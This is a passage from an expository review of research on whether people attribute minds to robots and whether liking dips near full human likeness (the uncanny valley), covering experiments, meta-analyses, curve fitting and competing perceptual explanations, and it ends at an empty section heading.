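Users of the Stanford computers were polite to the machine, then denied that they would ever be. Questionnaires share a weakness with those denials, because both record what people are willing to report. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2024) distinguishes asking whether a robot has particular capacities, which people can rate by degrees, from asking whether it has a mind, which is closer to a verdict about what sort of thing it is.

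One analysis combined six studies from the same research group, with 967 participants in all. Each participant had watched or met a humanoid robot named Ray, which took psychological tests, played games or behaved well or badly while a hidden person controlled it. The participants rated Ray's capacities on Malle's 20-question scale and then answered yes or no to whether it had a mind. About half said yes, so people no longer routinely deny that a robot has a mind, at least when it talks and has a face.

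Ratings of feeling best predicted whether people said Ray had a mind. Each extra point on the seven-point scale went with 76 percent higher odds of saying so, compared with 40 percent for perceiving and acting. Ratings of moral and social understanding had no reliable link with the answer. Yet the average rating for feeling was below the midpoint in all six studies, so many people who said Ray had a mind can't have meant that Ray felt much. Since nobody defined "mind" for them, some may have meant little more than a working computer. People also gave their ratings and their answer in the same sitting, so they may have decided about the mind first and then adjusted their ratings to fit.

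Koban and Banks offer several reasons why people might deny that a machine has a mind yet seem to treat it as if it had one. People may notice that they have just treated a machine as a person and be embarrassed to admit it. They may also judge capacities and minds by different standards, accepting that a robot remembers and even feels but denying that it has a mind because somebody manufactured it or because it has no soul. The impression of a mind may form quickly and without much thought, while people asked about it later give a considered opinion. People also change their view with the situation, treating a device as a companion while they chat with it and as a tool when they want something done.

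Their data can't show which of these explanations is right, because both measures were self-reports. Behaviour isn't a reliable guide to belief either. Koban and Banks cite soldiers who gave helper robots military honours and funerals as a sign that people readily credit simple machines with minds. But a unit might hold such a funeral as a joke or to mark a dangerous tour, without anyone thinking the robot had a mind. Bodily signals are ambiguous too. Bartneck and colleagues point out that heart rate and skin conductivity register excitement but can't distinguish anger from joy.

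The parking experiment measured perceived mind indirectly. Lebrun and colleagues asked people to explain in their own words why the offer was made, and sorted the answers into those that cited intentions or beliefs and those that cited programming or a malfunction. Only two people explained the man's offer mechanically. Mechanical explanations of the robots' offers were common when the offer was just a parking space, but people were more likely to talk about motives when it included an extra $10. Nobody had asked them whether a robot can have motives; they brought up the idea themselves when the behaviour was odd and might be to their disadvantage. Some of this is surely just the easiest way to talk, as it was for the student who wrote about a hero and his "sweet circle".

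Brain imaging could measure perceived animacy without depending on what people say. For *Perceiving Animacy in Robots*, a 2026 preprint, researchers scanned 13 people, who watched a robotic object make simple gestures and rated how animate it seemed. The object does not look human and is ambiguous in how alive it seems. The ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a part of the visual system known to respond differently to living things and objects, responded to the robot along the same gradient. On the left side, activity there was also related to each person's rating of how animate the robot was.

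The gradient is the firmer finding. It suggests that the brain processes a moving robot partly with the machinery it uses to tell animals from objects, which fits how easily Heider and Simmel's viewers saw characters in cardboard. The link with individual ratings came from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not set out to do, and 13 people are very few for a correlation. In a group that size, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to pass the usual threshold for significance, and an observed 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from just above zero to nearly 0.9. Activity in this region also can't show that a viewer believes the robot is alive, because the region responds to photographs of animals too, and nobody takes those for living things.

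## Whether liking drops near full human likeness, from 2009

Once researchers could score robots separately for human likeness and for how much people liked them, they could plot robots on Mori's two axes and look for a dip in liking near full human likeness. From 2009 they did this with an android, then with photographs of robot faces, and eventually with the pooled results of dozens of experiments. Their findings conflict less than they seem to, because some studies that found no dip included few or no robots in the part of the graph where it should appear.

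### Fitting a curve that turns twice

Suppose people have rated fifty robots, and each robot has an average score for human likeness, x, and for liking, y. A researcher can fit a formula to the fifty points by finding the numbers that bring its curve closest to them. A straight line has no turns, but adding a term in x² lets the curve turn once, forming a hill or a trough. Mori's curve turns twice, at the top of the first hill and at the bottom of the valley, and the simplest formula that can do this is a cubic, which also has a term in x³.

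An invented example is y = 4x³ − 8.4x² + 5.4x, where x runs from 0 (not at all human) to 1 (a real person). The slope, 12x² − 16.8x + 5.4, is zero at x = 0.5 and x = 0.9, so the curve turns at those points.

| Human likeness (x) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking (y) | 0 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Liking reaches 1.10 at x = 0.5, falls to 0.97 at x = 0.9 and then starts to recover. If a laboratory's most humanlike robot is at x = 0.6, its researchers will see liking rise steeply and then flatten, because the fall from 1.10 to 1.08 is much too small to notice in real ratings. Even if they make no mistakes, they can't know whether liking would dip or stay level for more humanlike robots.

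A plateau is also possible, since a cubic can rise without ever turning. If the 5.4 becomes 6, the slope never reaches zero, and liking keeps rising to 1.6, nearly levelling off around x = 0.7. A curve y = ax³ + bx² + cx turns twice only if b² is larger than 3ac. In both formulas b² is 70.56, but 3ac is 64.8 in the first and 72 in the altered one, so only the first curve turns.

A statistically significant x³ term doesn't establish a valley. The fitted curve also has to fall and rise again, with both turns inside the range of human likeness covered by the robots people were shown. Beyond that range, the curve's values are guesses.

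As *The inversion effect on the cubic humanness-uncanniness relation in humanlike agents* (2023) notes, both axes typically come from people's own ratings. A robot's place on the horizontal axis can therefore depend on who rated it and what else they had seen. (With eeriness on the vertical axis, the valley becomes a hill.)

### An android and the man it copies

Few laboratories can afford several androids, so early tests with physical robots could measure liking at only a few levels of human likeness. Geminoid HI-1, an android copy of Ishiguro, allowed a comparison in which the man and the machine were equally attractive. In *My Robotic Doppelgänger*, Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009) seated 32 students from Japanese universities a metre away from Ishiguro, the android, and the android with a lighted visor in place of its glasses, which the researchers hoped would make it look less human.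 In each meeting, the man or the android asked the student a simple question, such as their name or age, and thanked them for the answer. The android spoke with Ishiguro's recorded voice and moved its lips in time with it.

With half of the students, Ishiguro and the android looked around and shifted a little, as people do in conversation. With the other half, the two stared straight ahead and moved only their lips and eyelids. After every meeting, the students rated how humanlike and how likable their partner was, on seven-point scales between pairs of words such as awful and nice.

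The students rated Ishiguro as clearly more humanlike than the android, with or without the visor, but they did not like him significantly more or find the android significantly eerier. Movement had no significant effect on liking either. Ishiguro seemed less human when he sat and stared, but the android did not. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that nobody should still use the uncanny valley as a reason to hold back android development. They also suspected that the idea is popular because it lets developers blame a bad reception on human nature instead of on the robot.

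The suspicion may well be right, but the conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. To check whether repeated meetings had influenced the ratings, Bartneck and colleagues also analysed each student's first meeting alone, which left ten or eleven students per group. In that analysis, even ratings of human likeness did not differ significantly between the man and his robot copy, so it could easily have failed to detect a difference in liking. The main analysis was more sensitive because every student met all three partners, but it was still small.

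The design also couldn't have revealed a valley. The visor failed to make the android seem less human, so the experiment in effect compared only two levels of human likeness. Without a plain robot, it couldn't show liking rising before it fell.

Bartneck and colleagues suggest they may have found no effect because students judged robots and people by different standards. The questionnaire asked students to evaluate "this robot" or "this person", so an android that was very nice for a robot and a professor who was moderately nice for a person could both get a five. Different standards could hide or create a difference whenever people rate robots and humans on the same liking scale.

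### Eighty robot faces and a money game

To get enough points for a curve, *Navigating a social world with robot partners* (Mathur and Reichling, 2016) used photographs of the faces of 80 real robots. Mathur and Reichling chose the robots by fixed rules so that their own expectations would not affect the selection. According to Slate's *research supports the uncanny valley theory of human robot interaction* (2015), the rules excluded toys, because manufacturers often make them adorable, and required that the robot be able to move. Because the robots were real, the ghostly edges of morphed pictures could not explain the results.

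Participants rated each face from "extremely mechanical" to "extremely human-like". They also imagined an everyday interaction with the robot, such as asking it a question at a museum's information desk, and rated how friendly or creepy the interaction might be. In a separate task, they decided how much money, up to $100, to give each robot in the hope of a return.

Liking rose as the faces became more human, then fell, as Mori had proposed. Mathur and Reichling found that the dip also affected the money game, and took this as a sign that it influences decisions about trust even when people aren't asked how they feel. The money result has not held up as well as the ratings. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, calculated effect sizes from 72 studies and found no statistically significant effect on investment.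 They add that it is unclear what the players thought they were doing, since someone can invest in a photographed robot as if it had intentions without believing it has any.

The liking question has a flaw too. Its scale ran from "less friendly; more unpleasant and creepy" to "more friendly and pleasant; less creepy", so someone who found a face cold but not creepy could not record that. The ratings show that reactions got worse, but not whether people felt eeriness or ordinary dislike. Mathur told Discover that looking at these robots produces "a complex feeling of revulsion and creepiness", which is probably accurate, but it is the researcher's description and not something participants reported in their ratings.

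### Pictures that people could dismiss

A year later, Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, measured eeriness by itself and let people remove pictures they didn't want to see. They showed 72 participants 60 photographs for twelve seconds each, and participants could press the space bar to blank the screen for the rest of that time. Afterwards the participants said why they had or hadn't pressed it, and rated how eerie the robot or person was.

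There were ten photographs in each of six groups.

| Group | Eeriness rating | Pictures dismissed early | Dismissals from being unnerved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly mechanical robots | 2.50 | 30% | 8% |
| Robots with mismatched features, such as a lifelike head on a mechanical body | 6.09 | 46% | 52% |
| Androids that people could mistake for humans | 3.57 | 32% | 32% |
| People wearing black contact lenses that covered the whole eye | 6.05 | 48% | 51% |
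| People with bionic limbs | 4.50 | 27% | 9% |
| People of ordinary appearance | 1.26 | 37% | 3% |

Strait and colleagues combined the four middle groups into one "highly humanlike" category. Its average eeriness rating was 5.05, compared with 2.50 for the mechanical robots and 1.26 for ordinary people, and they called this a clear and consistent valley. The category is odd, though, because half of the individuals in it were people. A woman in black contact lenses, for example, is fully human but looks alarming, which is why horror films use such lenses.

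The effect is weaker without the altered people. Participants rated the androids about one point eerier than the mechanical robots but dismissed them hardly any more often. The mismatched robots, such as those with a realistic head on a metal torso, did much worse on every measure, so the problem may be the combination of parts more than the degree of human likeness.

Pressing the space bar is a poor measure of unease by itself. Participants dismissed more than a third of the ordinary people, nearly always out of boredom. They dismissed people with bionic limbs less often than anyone else because they found them interesting. Their stated reasons are more informative, but the last column of the table comes from only 23 of the 72 participants.

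### Where the bottom of the valley lies

The 2016 set had few faces that were very close to human. Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020), in *Uncanny but not confusing*, filled this gap by adding photographs of real people, some with unusually perfect faces and some with noticeable irregularities. The new set had 122 robots and 60 humans, all facing the camera with a neutral expression, and at least 20 faces in each quarter of the scale from mechanical to human. The researchers registered their methods in advance and recruited 358 participants, mostly young women, at six colleges and universities in the United States, Hungary, the Netherlands and Italy. Each participant rated all the faces for human likeness and, about two weeks later, for liking, with the same questions as in 2016.

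The researchers fitted formulas with more and more terms and chose between them with Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. The best was a sixth-degree polynomial, with terms up to x⁶. It can bend in more places than a cubic, and its hill and valley can have different shapes. Both scales ran from −100 to 100.

| Point on the curve | Human likeness | Liking |
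|---|---|---|
| First peak | −80.9 | −18.0 |
| Bottom of the valley | −23.6 | −67.4 |
| Second peak | 93.2 | 59.6 |

This is among the best evidence for a valley in reactions to robots, but it differs from Mori's drawing in two ways. The first peak is below zero, so a designer who follows Mori's advice and stops there would make a robot that people mildly dislike. The lowest point is at a score of −23.6, about 38 percent of the way from mechanical to human, rather than near full human likeness. Participants almost always classified the faces there as robots. On these figures, the best-liked faces are nearly indistinguishable from people.

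Mori's idea depends on the left-hand slope of the valley, where liking falls by almost 50 points as the faces become more human. The right-hand slope is less informative because much of it comes from photographs of real people, who averaged 71.5 for human likeness, while the robots averaged −53.5. It is hardly surprising that people would rather talk to a person than to a strange-looking robot.

The curve describes average ratings of each face. When Mathur and colleagues analysed individual ratings instead, the relationship was much weaker. They explain that one person's judgment of how human a face looks is noisy and that averaging removes the noise. The smooth curve is therefore a poor guide to how a particular person will react to a particular robot.

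### Two meta-analyses and two answers

A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Two meta-analyses published in 2022 seem to disagree about whether liking drops near full human likeness.

Diel and colleagues searched for papers with "uncanny valley" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 72 usable studies in 56 papers. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread of individual ratings. If people rate plain robots 3.5 and androids 2.5, and ratings typically stray about one point from the average, g is about 1. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The average across 247 effect sizes was 1.01 excluding two outliers strongly in the opposite direction, and 0.95 including them.

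Small studies reported bigger effects than large ones, a common sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished. When Diel and colleagues removed the 66 least precise results, the average effect fell from 1.01 to 0.68. They had also left out 26 otherwise suitable studies that gave too little information to calculate an effect size, and most of the missing results were non-significant. The true average is therefore probably lower than 1.01. It is unlikely to be zero, since a further check on the distribution of significant results found evidence of a real effect and no sign that selective reporting had created it.

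An effect size compares conditions, so it doesn't show the shape of a curve. Where they could, Diel and colleagues calculated the fall from the first peak to the bottom of the valley separately from the climb out. The fall had a g of 0.64 and the climb 1.34. As in the 2020 study, the climb could arise just because people prefer humans. Diel and colleagues point out that this preference also makes liking a bad measure of the fall, because an android, however uncanny, may seem more lifelike and familiar than a mechanical robot of a new design. Words such as "eerie" and "creepy" measure the fall better.

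Mara, Appel and Gnambs took a narrower approach in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, including only real robots that people had met or had seen in photographs or videos, and only studies that used the Godspeed questions for both human likeness and liking. Those questions have critics, but using them throughout made the studies comparable. This left 131 ratings of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants.

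Mara and colleagues fitted a cubic curve and found that liking rose with human likeness, then levelled off about three quarters of the way along the scale without falling. But the median robot scored 2.61 out of 5 for human likeness, and hardly any scored above 3.5, so their data stop at about the same point as the imaginary laboratory's, whose best robot was at 0.6. They write that they can neither confirm nor reject the idea that androids put people off.

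| | Diel and colleagues | Mara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | robots, androids, animated characters, blended and distorted faces, some animals | real robots |
| Which studies qualified | those that tested for an uncanny valley | those that used two of the Godspeed questionnaires, whatever their aim |
| Measures of the reaction | 53, including eeriness, liking and viewing time | liking |
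| Highest human likeness | often real people | rarely above 3.5 out of 5 |
| Result | a large effect | a rise and then a plateau |

The choice of material explains most of the difference. Researchers testing for an uncanny valley choose or make pictures that might fall into it. Distorted faces produced the largest average effect in Diel and colleagues' analysis, at 1.46, but most people would find a face with its eyes moved apart eerie, and no theory about robots is needed to explain why. In the studies that Mara and colleagues collected, a third of the ratings were of Nao, a small plastic humanoid that was not built to pass for a person. These ratings often came from experiments about something else.

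When Diel and colleagues looked only at studies that compared existing robots, characters or people in standardised pictures, the effect was 0.82, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 1.77. Only three studies met these stricter conditions, so this is weak evidence either way.

Mara and colleagues' data also raise doubts about the human-likeness scores on the horizontal axis. In their supplementary table, the three highest average scores, from 3.82 to 4.14, all belong to Arash, a robot that children rated in two studies from Iran. Geminoid F, an android modelled on a woman, scored only 3.13, less than Nao did in several groups. It is hard to believe that Nao looks more human than an android with skin and hair. Most groups rated a single robot, so they had no other robot to compare it with, and people who saw an android may well have compared it with a real woman.

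In one study in the table, people rated three robots using the same questions. Robi, a small toy-like humanoid, scored 2.31 for human likeness and 4.11 for liking. My Keepon, a little yellow toy, scored 2.54 and 3.88. Geminoid F scored 3.13 and 3.05, so the most humanlike of the three was the least liked, by 0.83 points. Mori would have predicted this, but three robots can't show whether liking would rise again for even more humanlike ones, and these three also differ in many other ways.

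In a third, broader meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (2021), Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch pooled 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants, that compared robots with more and fewer humanlike features. Humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses, and it helped most consistently when the robot's job was social. It brought no reliable gain in how safe people felt, how much empathy they had for the robot, or how well they did a task with it. This suggests that people can like a robot more without feeling safer with it. These comparisons provide little evidence about androids, but they fit the rising left-hand part of the curves.

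### Movement and speech

Mara and colleagues also tested Mori's idea that movement strengthens every reaction. Moving robots scored 0.35 points higher than still ones for human likeness on the five-point scale, but people did not like them reliably more or less. The curve had much the same shape whether or not the robots moved. People liked talking robots about 0.27 points more than silent ones but did not find them reliably more humanlike.

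If the result is right, making a robot move may make it seem more human without making it better liked. But Mara and colleagues had only 19 ratings of still robots, and the people who coded the studies often disagreed about whether a robot had moved at all. Their agreement on that point was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with a median of 0.90 across everything they coded.

Mara and colleagues say their data require them to reject Mori's idea about movement. That conclusion seems too strong for another reason. Mori's most striking examples, the motorised hand and the mannequins that start to move at night, are already in the valley, where the meta-analysis had almost no data. The 2009 experiment did include an android, but its "still" version blinked and talked.

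How a figure moves may matter more than whether it moves. Diel and colleagues found a significant effect in studies that distorted natural movement, for example by changing how a figure walked. That fits the exposition robot whose smile turned creepy at half speed. Moving well could make a robot more likeable and moving badly could make it less so, in which case the average effect of movement would be near zero.

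### Tests since 2023

Recent experiments still find different curves for different kinds of images. *A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (2024) describes work in which liking dipped for pictures of robots, rose in a straight line for painted images, and flattened for computer-generated faces. The flattening resembles the plateau in the pooled robot ratings, but a shortage of humanlike examples can't explain it in the same way, because computer-generated faces have human proportions from the start. They may never look mechanical enough to show the early rise in liking that comes before a dip.

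In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (2025), participants rated eight pictures each of robots, androids and people using questions from the Godspeed set. Androids scored lowest on being likeable, being friendly and making people feel relaxed. The scores for robots and androids were usually closer to each other than to the scores for people. This matches the pattern in the meta-analysis, with a small drop in liking into the uncanny valley and a large rise out of it.

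Computer-generated humans may already look realistic enough to be past the uncanny valley. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent* (2025), a review of research on the uncanny valley and trust, includes a 2024 experiment by Bae and colleagues in which 280 people watched videos online. About half saw ordinary digital humans and the others saw "meta-humans", which are much more realistic. The meta-humans seemed more human, and people were more willing to accept them and to buy from them, though their behaviour was still less convincing than their looks. The experiment compared only two kinds of character, so it can't show a valley, but it suggests that more realism can help once a figure is already close to human. This is consistent with both Mori's proposal and the 2020 curve.

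Researchers still don't agree on the point at which liking starts to fall. *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism* (2026) concludes that the border is unclear and may vary with conditions. For the faces in the 2020 study, liking started to fall about a tenth of the way from mechanical to human, much earlier than Mori had drawn it. Some of this disagreement must come from the rating scales, because a rating of 40 percent human has no fixed meaning and two laboratories can give the same robot quite different scores.

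Nearly all of these tests also concern how something looks. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (2026) notes that research on the valley has mostly followed Mori in treating human likeness as outward appearance, and many of the larger experiments used still photographs. Participants judged what it might be like to ask a robot a question at a museum without ever hearing it answer.

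## Explanations from how faces and bodies look, from 2011

Ratings of robot faces suggest that people's liking can fall as machines begin to look human, but the ratings don't show why. Some hotel guests, for example, might find an android receptionist eerie if its skin and hair are convincing but its eyes are dull and its head turns in small jerks. Psychologists have proposed several explanations that depend only on what the guests see and hear, not on what they believe about the machine's mind.

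The guests may be unsure what it is. Modern versions of Jentsch's theory attribute uncanny feelings to doubt about whether a thing is alive, human or real. If doubt is the cause, the faces people find hardest to classify should be the eeriest, and a figure half hidden in a dark corridor could be as eerie as an android.

Alternatively, the guests may know that it is a robot but notice that some of its features look more real than others, which researchers call perceptual mismatch. If this explanation is right, lifelike skin with dull eyes should be more unsettling than a face that looks artificial all over.

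The android may also seem eerie because it disrupts how people read a face as a whole. People recognise faces largely from how the features are arranged, such as the distance between the eyes, which psychologists call configural processing. This skill comes from long practice and works poorly when a face is upside down. If disrupting it causes the eeriness, small errors should matter most in the kinds of face people know best, and turning the picture upside down should weaken the effect.

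The brain also predicts what it is about to see. A human face leads people to expect human movement, so a jerky head movement would produce a prediction error, a signal of the gap between what the brain expected and what it saw. Prediction errors could be how mismatched features or odd proportions come to feel eerie, so this explanation is compatible with both of those.

Dull eyes and stiff movements are also signs of illness and death. Mori guessed that the eerie feeling protects people from such dangers, and later versions of his idea focus on infection. People catch diseases most easily from closely related species, so they should react most strongly to flawed humanlike figures, less to flawed animal figures, and not at all to flawed drawings of objects such as houses.

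### Mismatched features and hard-to-classify faces

In *A mismatch in the human realism of face and voice produces an uncanny valley* (2011), Mitchell, Szerszen, MacDorman and colleagues paired a human or robot face with a human or synthetic voice. People found a robot with a human voice and a person with a synthetic voice eerier than the matched pairs. Doubt about whether the figure is human doesn't explain this well, because a person with a synthetic voice is still plainly a person. However, viewers may have found the mismatched clips eerie partly because they seemed badly dubbed.

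MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, tested the two explanations against each other. They made computer models of real people, animals and objects, and blended each model step by step into a photograph of the original. The model and the photograph lined up, so the blends had no ghostly edges. In one series, every part of the picture became more realistic at the same rate. In the others, one set of features became more realistic as another became less so. For human faces, one set was the eyes, eyelashes and mouth, and the other was the skin, nose and eyebrows.

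Over three rounds of experiments, 548 participants classified the pictures and rated how eerie and how warm they seemed. Mixing levels of realism made pictures of people and animals seem eerier and colder, but not pictures of objects. The pictures that were hardest to classify were neither the eeriest nor the coldest. This fits the 2020 curve, where almost everyone took the faces at the lowest point for robots.

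Yamada and colleagues had earlier found the opposite. Among their blends of a real, a drawn and a stuffed-toy face, people least liked the ones that took longest to classify. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay object that one of the blended faces had two noses, and that Yamada's team measured only liking, so the experiment doesn't show whether people found the faces eerie.

The effect of mismatch was fairly small, though. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) reports that faces were eerier when they looked artificial all over than when only part of them did. Making the whole face half as real raised eeriness by 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for only the eyes and mouth. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay suggest that even a uniform computer model contains mismatches, since eyes are harder to model than skin. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute,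 because any face recognisable as artificial would then count as mismatched.

Chattopadhyay and MacDorman (2016), in *Familiar faces rendered strange*, ask why a mismatch feels eerie. In their experiment with 365 participants, mixing levels of realism made people and animals look less familiar, but not objects. They argue that years of looking at faces make people expert at reading them and narrow what they accept as normal, so a face can closely resemble a real one and still seem foreign.

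### Nine kinds of theory in one experiment

Diel and MacDorman sorted the proposed explanations into nine classes and tested them together. They showed 136 online participants 50 grey pictures of ten kinds. Several kinds relied on the Thatcher illusion, in which a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when the face is upright, but people hardly notice anything wrong when the whole picture is upside down. The researchers also inverted the eyes and mouths of cats and the doors and windows of houses. They included greebles too, computer-drawn objects that belong to no familiar category.

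Participants rated eeriness from 0 to 100.

| Pictures | Compared with | Extra eeriness |
|---|---|---|
| Human faces with inverted eyes and mouth | normal human faces | 49.1 |
| Cats' faces with inverted eyes and mouth | normal cats' faces | 30.9 |
| Houses with inverted doors and windows | normal houses | 13.0 |
| Human faces with distorted proportions | normal human faces | 55.1 |
| People with severe facial disfigurement | other people's faces | 52.5 |
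| Diseased body parts | normal human faces | 41.5 |
| Greebles | normal people, cats and houses | 26.7 |

Diel and MacDorman also checked whether inverting features had a greater effect on people than on cats, and on cats than on houses. This brought the total to nine differences, all statistically significant. Theories of whole-face reading predicted eight, as did a theory that unusual features are eerie in proportion to how human the thing looks. Disease avoidance predicted seven, but it can't explain why a house with upside-down windows should be eerie. Mismatch predicted six, and doubt about categories only three, or five in Jentsch's version. Doubt about categories can't explain the rating of a person with a facial disfigurement, who is obviously human.

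These totals are of limited use because every comparison showed a difference, so a theory's score was just the number of differences it predicted. A theory that everything odd is eerie would have done at least as well as the top-scoring theories. The experiment could show that a theory missed differences, but not that it predicted eeriness where there was none. Diel and MacDorman also warn that the totals depend partly on which comparisons they chose.

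The order of the effects is better evidence. Inverting features added 49 points for people, 31 for cats and 13 for houses, even though the inverted parts filled the most of the picture in houses and the least in human faces. A theory in which all mismatches are equally bad can't explain this order. A theory based on expertise can, since people have far more practice with human faces than with cat faces and can tolerate a lot of variety in houses. Disease avoidance also predicts the gap between people and cats. The study used only still pictures, and none showed a robot. Diel and MacDorman acknowledge that people may dislike an upside-down window and an android for different reasons.

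### Straight lines instead of a valley

If expertise makes people sensitive to errors, Mori's curve may be a by-product of a simpler relationship. Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Rethinking the uncanny valley as a moderated linear function*, propose that eeriness rises in a straight line as a thing departs from what is normal for its type, and that the line is steeper for types people are expert at reading. These invented ratings, from 0 to 100, show how straight lines could still produce a valley.

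| Face | Human likeness | Eeriness |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, distorted | 10 | 42 |
| Robot, normal | 20 | 40 |
| Cartoon, distorted | 40 | 36 |
| Cartoon, normal | 50 | 25 |
| Real person, distorted | 75 | 60 |
| Real person, normal | 100 | 5 |

Distortion makes each type of face eerier, by 2 points for the robot, 11 for the cartoon and 55 for the real person. But plotting all six faces by human likeness, without separating the types, would show eeriness falling from 42 to 25, jumping to 60 and dropping to 5, which is Mori's valley upside down. A mechanical robot can have its eyes almost anywhere without seeming much eerier, but an android would be like the distorted person, realistic enough for people to judge it by the standards of a real face and notice each mistake.

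Diel and Lewis tested this on 120 psychology students at Cardiff University, with photographs of people, cartoons, drawings, computer-generated faces and robots. They moved the eyes closer together or further apart in steps of 10 percent of an eye's width, and the mouth up or down in steps of 25 percent of its height. The students rated how eerie, strange and humanlike each version was.

The students also did a memory test to measure expertise. They studied 60 undistorted faces, half of them upside down, and then tried to pick them out from a set of 120. Someone who recognised 80 percent of upright faces but 60 percent of inverted ones would score 1 − 60/80, or 0.25, and someone who recognised both equally well would score zero. The students were reliably better at recognising upright faces than inverted ones only for real people and cartoons. As predicted, each step of distortion added more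 eeriness to the types of face with higher scores.

Diel and Lewis then compared their formula with a cubic curve. The cubic curve explained 43 percent of the variation in eeriness, and the new formula explained 46 percent. The new formula also had a better (lower) score on Akaike's criterion, 137,213 compared with 137,770. They conclude that their model is both simpler and more accurate.

The gain in accuracy is modest, and the claim of simplicity is doubtful because the winning formula included human likeness and the type of face as well as distortion and expertise. A version with just distortion and expertise explained 37 percent, less than the cubic curve did. It therefore seems that expertise helps explain why a valley appears but can't yet replace human likeness altogether. The proposal explains some things that Mori's axis can't, such as why distorted cats and houses seem eerie. It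 is harder to apply to a new robot, because somebody first has to decide what a normal robot of that type looks like.

An experiment with moving faces gives the expertise account some weaker support. In *The inversion effect on the cubic humanness-uncanniness relation in humanlike agents*, 64 Japanese volunteers watched clips of people, computer-generated faces and an android called Nikola looking happy or angry. In some clips, parts of the upper face started to move up to a second late. A cubic curve described the relation between human likeness and eeriness when the faces were upright, while a straight line was enough when they were upside down. But for upright faces, the curve's score on Akaike's criterion was only one point better than the line's (10,109 against 10,110), a negligible difference. The curve also had no turning point, so it showed no uncanny valley, possibly because the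 clips included no plainly mechanical faces.

### When the face says human and the movement says machine

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can separate doubt from prediction error. Suppose that half of the hotel's receptionists are people and half are robots. All the people have lifelike faces, but only 5 percent of the robots do. Two percent of the people and 60 percent of the robots move jerkily. Robots with lifelike faces are as likely to move jerkily as other robots.

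A guest sees a receptionist with a lifelike face and jerky movements. The chance of meeting a person like that is 0.5 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.010. The chance of meeting such a robot is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.015. The total is 0.025, so the guest should be 60 percent sure the receptionist is a robot (0.015/0.025). The guest should also be surprised, because only one receptionist in 40 is like this. Statisticians measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 3.69 here.

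| What the guest sees | Chance that it is a robot | How common it is | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelike face, smooth movement | 2% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Mechanical face, jerky movement | 100% | 28.5% | 1.26 |
| Lifelike face, jerky movement | 60% | 2.5% | 3.69 |
| The same, if only 0.1% of people move jerkily | 97% | 1.55% | 4.17 |

In the last row, the guest is almost certain that it is a robot but is more surprised than in any earlier row. The guest can also be in doubt without being surprised. For example, a silhouette behind frosted glass could be a person or a robot, but either would be expected to look like that there. Doubt would be the better explanation if the guest found the silhouette eerie, and surprise would be the better one if only the jerky android were eerie.

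Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, turn this reasoning into a model for engineers. They treat human likeness as a number, y, and give each category a typical value, m, and a spread. An observer likes a thing to the extent that a category explains it well, which the model scores as

−½ ln(2πV) − (y − m)²/(2V),

where V adds the category's spread to the uncertainty of the observer's view. The second term is a penalty for being far from what is typical. The model then averages the robot score and the human score, weighted by how probable each category is.

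In Honda and colleagues' main simulation, the typical robot is at 0 and the typical person at 10. V is 12 for robots, which vary a lot, and 3 for people. A face at 6 scores −3.66 as a robot and −4.13 as a person. The observer would be about 62 percent sure that the face is a robot's, so the weighted score is −3.84.

| Human likeness (y) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity in the model | −2.16 | −2.33 | −2.87 | −3.84 | −2.31 | −1.51 |

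This gives a valley at about 6, because a face there is a poor example of both categories. The first peak is at the typical robot, so Mori's advice to stop at that peak amounts to building robots that look the way people expect robots to look. A second version of the model has separate numbers for looks and movement, and a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between them. In that version, a robot that is halfway human in both scores higher than one that looks human and moves like a machine. The same formula produces one dip from an in-between appearance and another from a mismatch between looks and movement.

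According to the model, designers can also adjust two less obvious things: how firm an idea people have of what robots look like, and how closely they inspect the one in front of them. Honda and colleagues tested both by showing 33 adults blends of robot and human faces. Before each blend, participants saw the robot it came from, sometimes blurred. Blurring the blend raised familiarity ratings, mostly for the middle pictures, and made the dip shallower, as the model predicted. Showing a sharp picture of the robot first raised ratings slightly regardless of how human the blend looked, whereas the model predicted a gain for robot-like faces and a loss for those in the middle.

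Honda and colleagues count three of their four predictions as confirmed. That is generous, because the gain from the sharp picture was not specific to robot-like faces. Blurring could also have helped just by hiding flaws from merging two faces. Their suggestions for real robots, such as matte surfaces and sunglasses that draw attention away from the eyes, are sensible but go beyond an experiment with still pictures.

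The model's larger assumption, that people like whatever doesn't surprise them, is often wrong. Diel and MacDorman point out that people find make-up attractive even though it leaves some features looking less real than others, and that they also find slightly enlarged eyes attractive. A theory of prediction error has to explain why some errors are eerie and others pleasant. Brain scans can't settle this yet because, according to Diel and Lewis, no brain or bodily response has appeared consistently across eerie faces, bodies, movements and animals.

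### Macaques and their avatars

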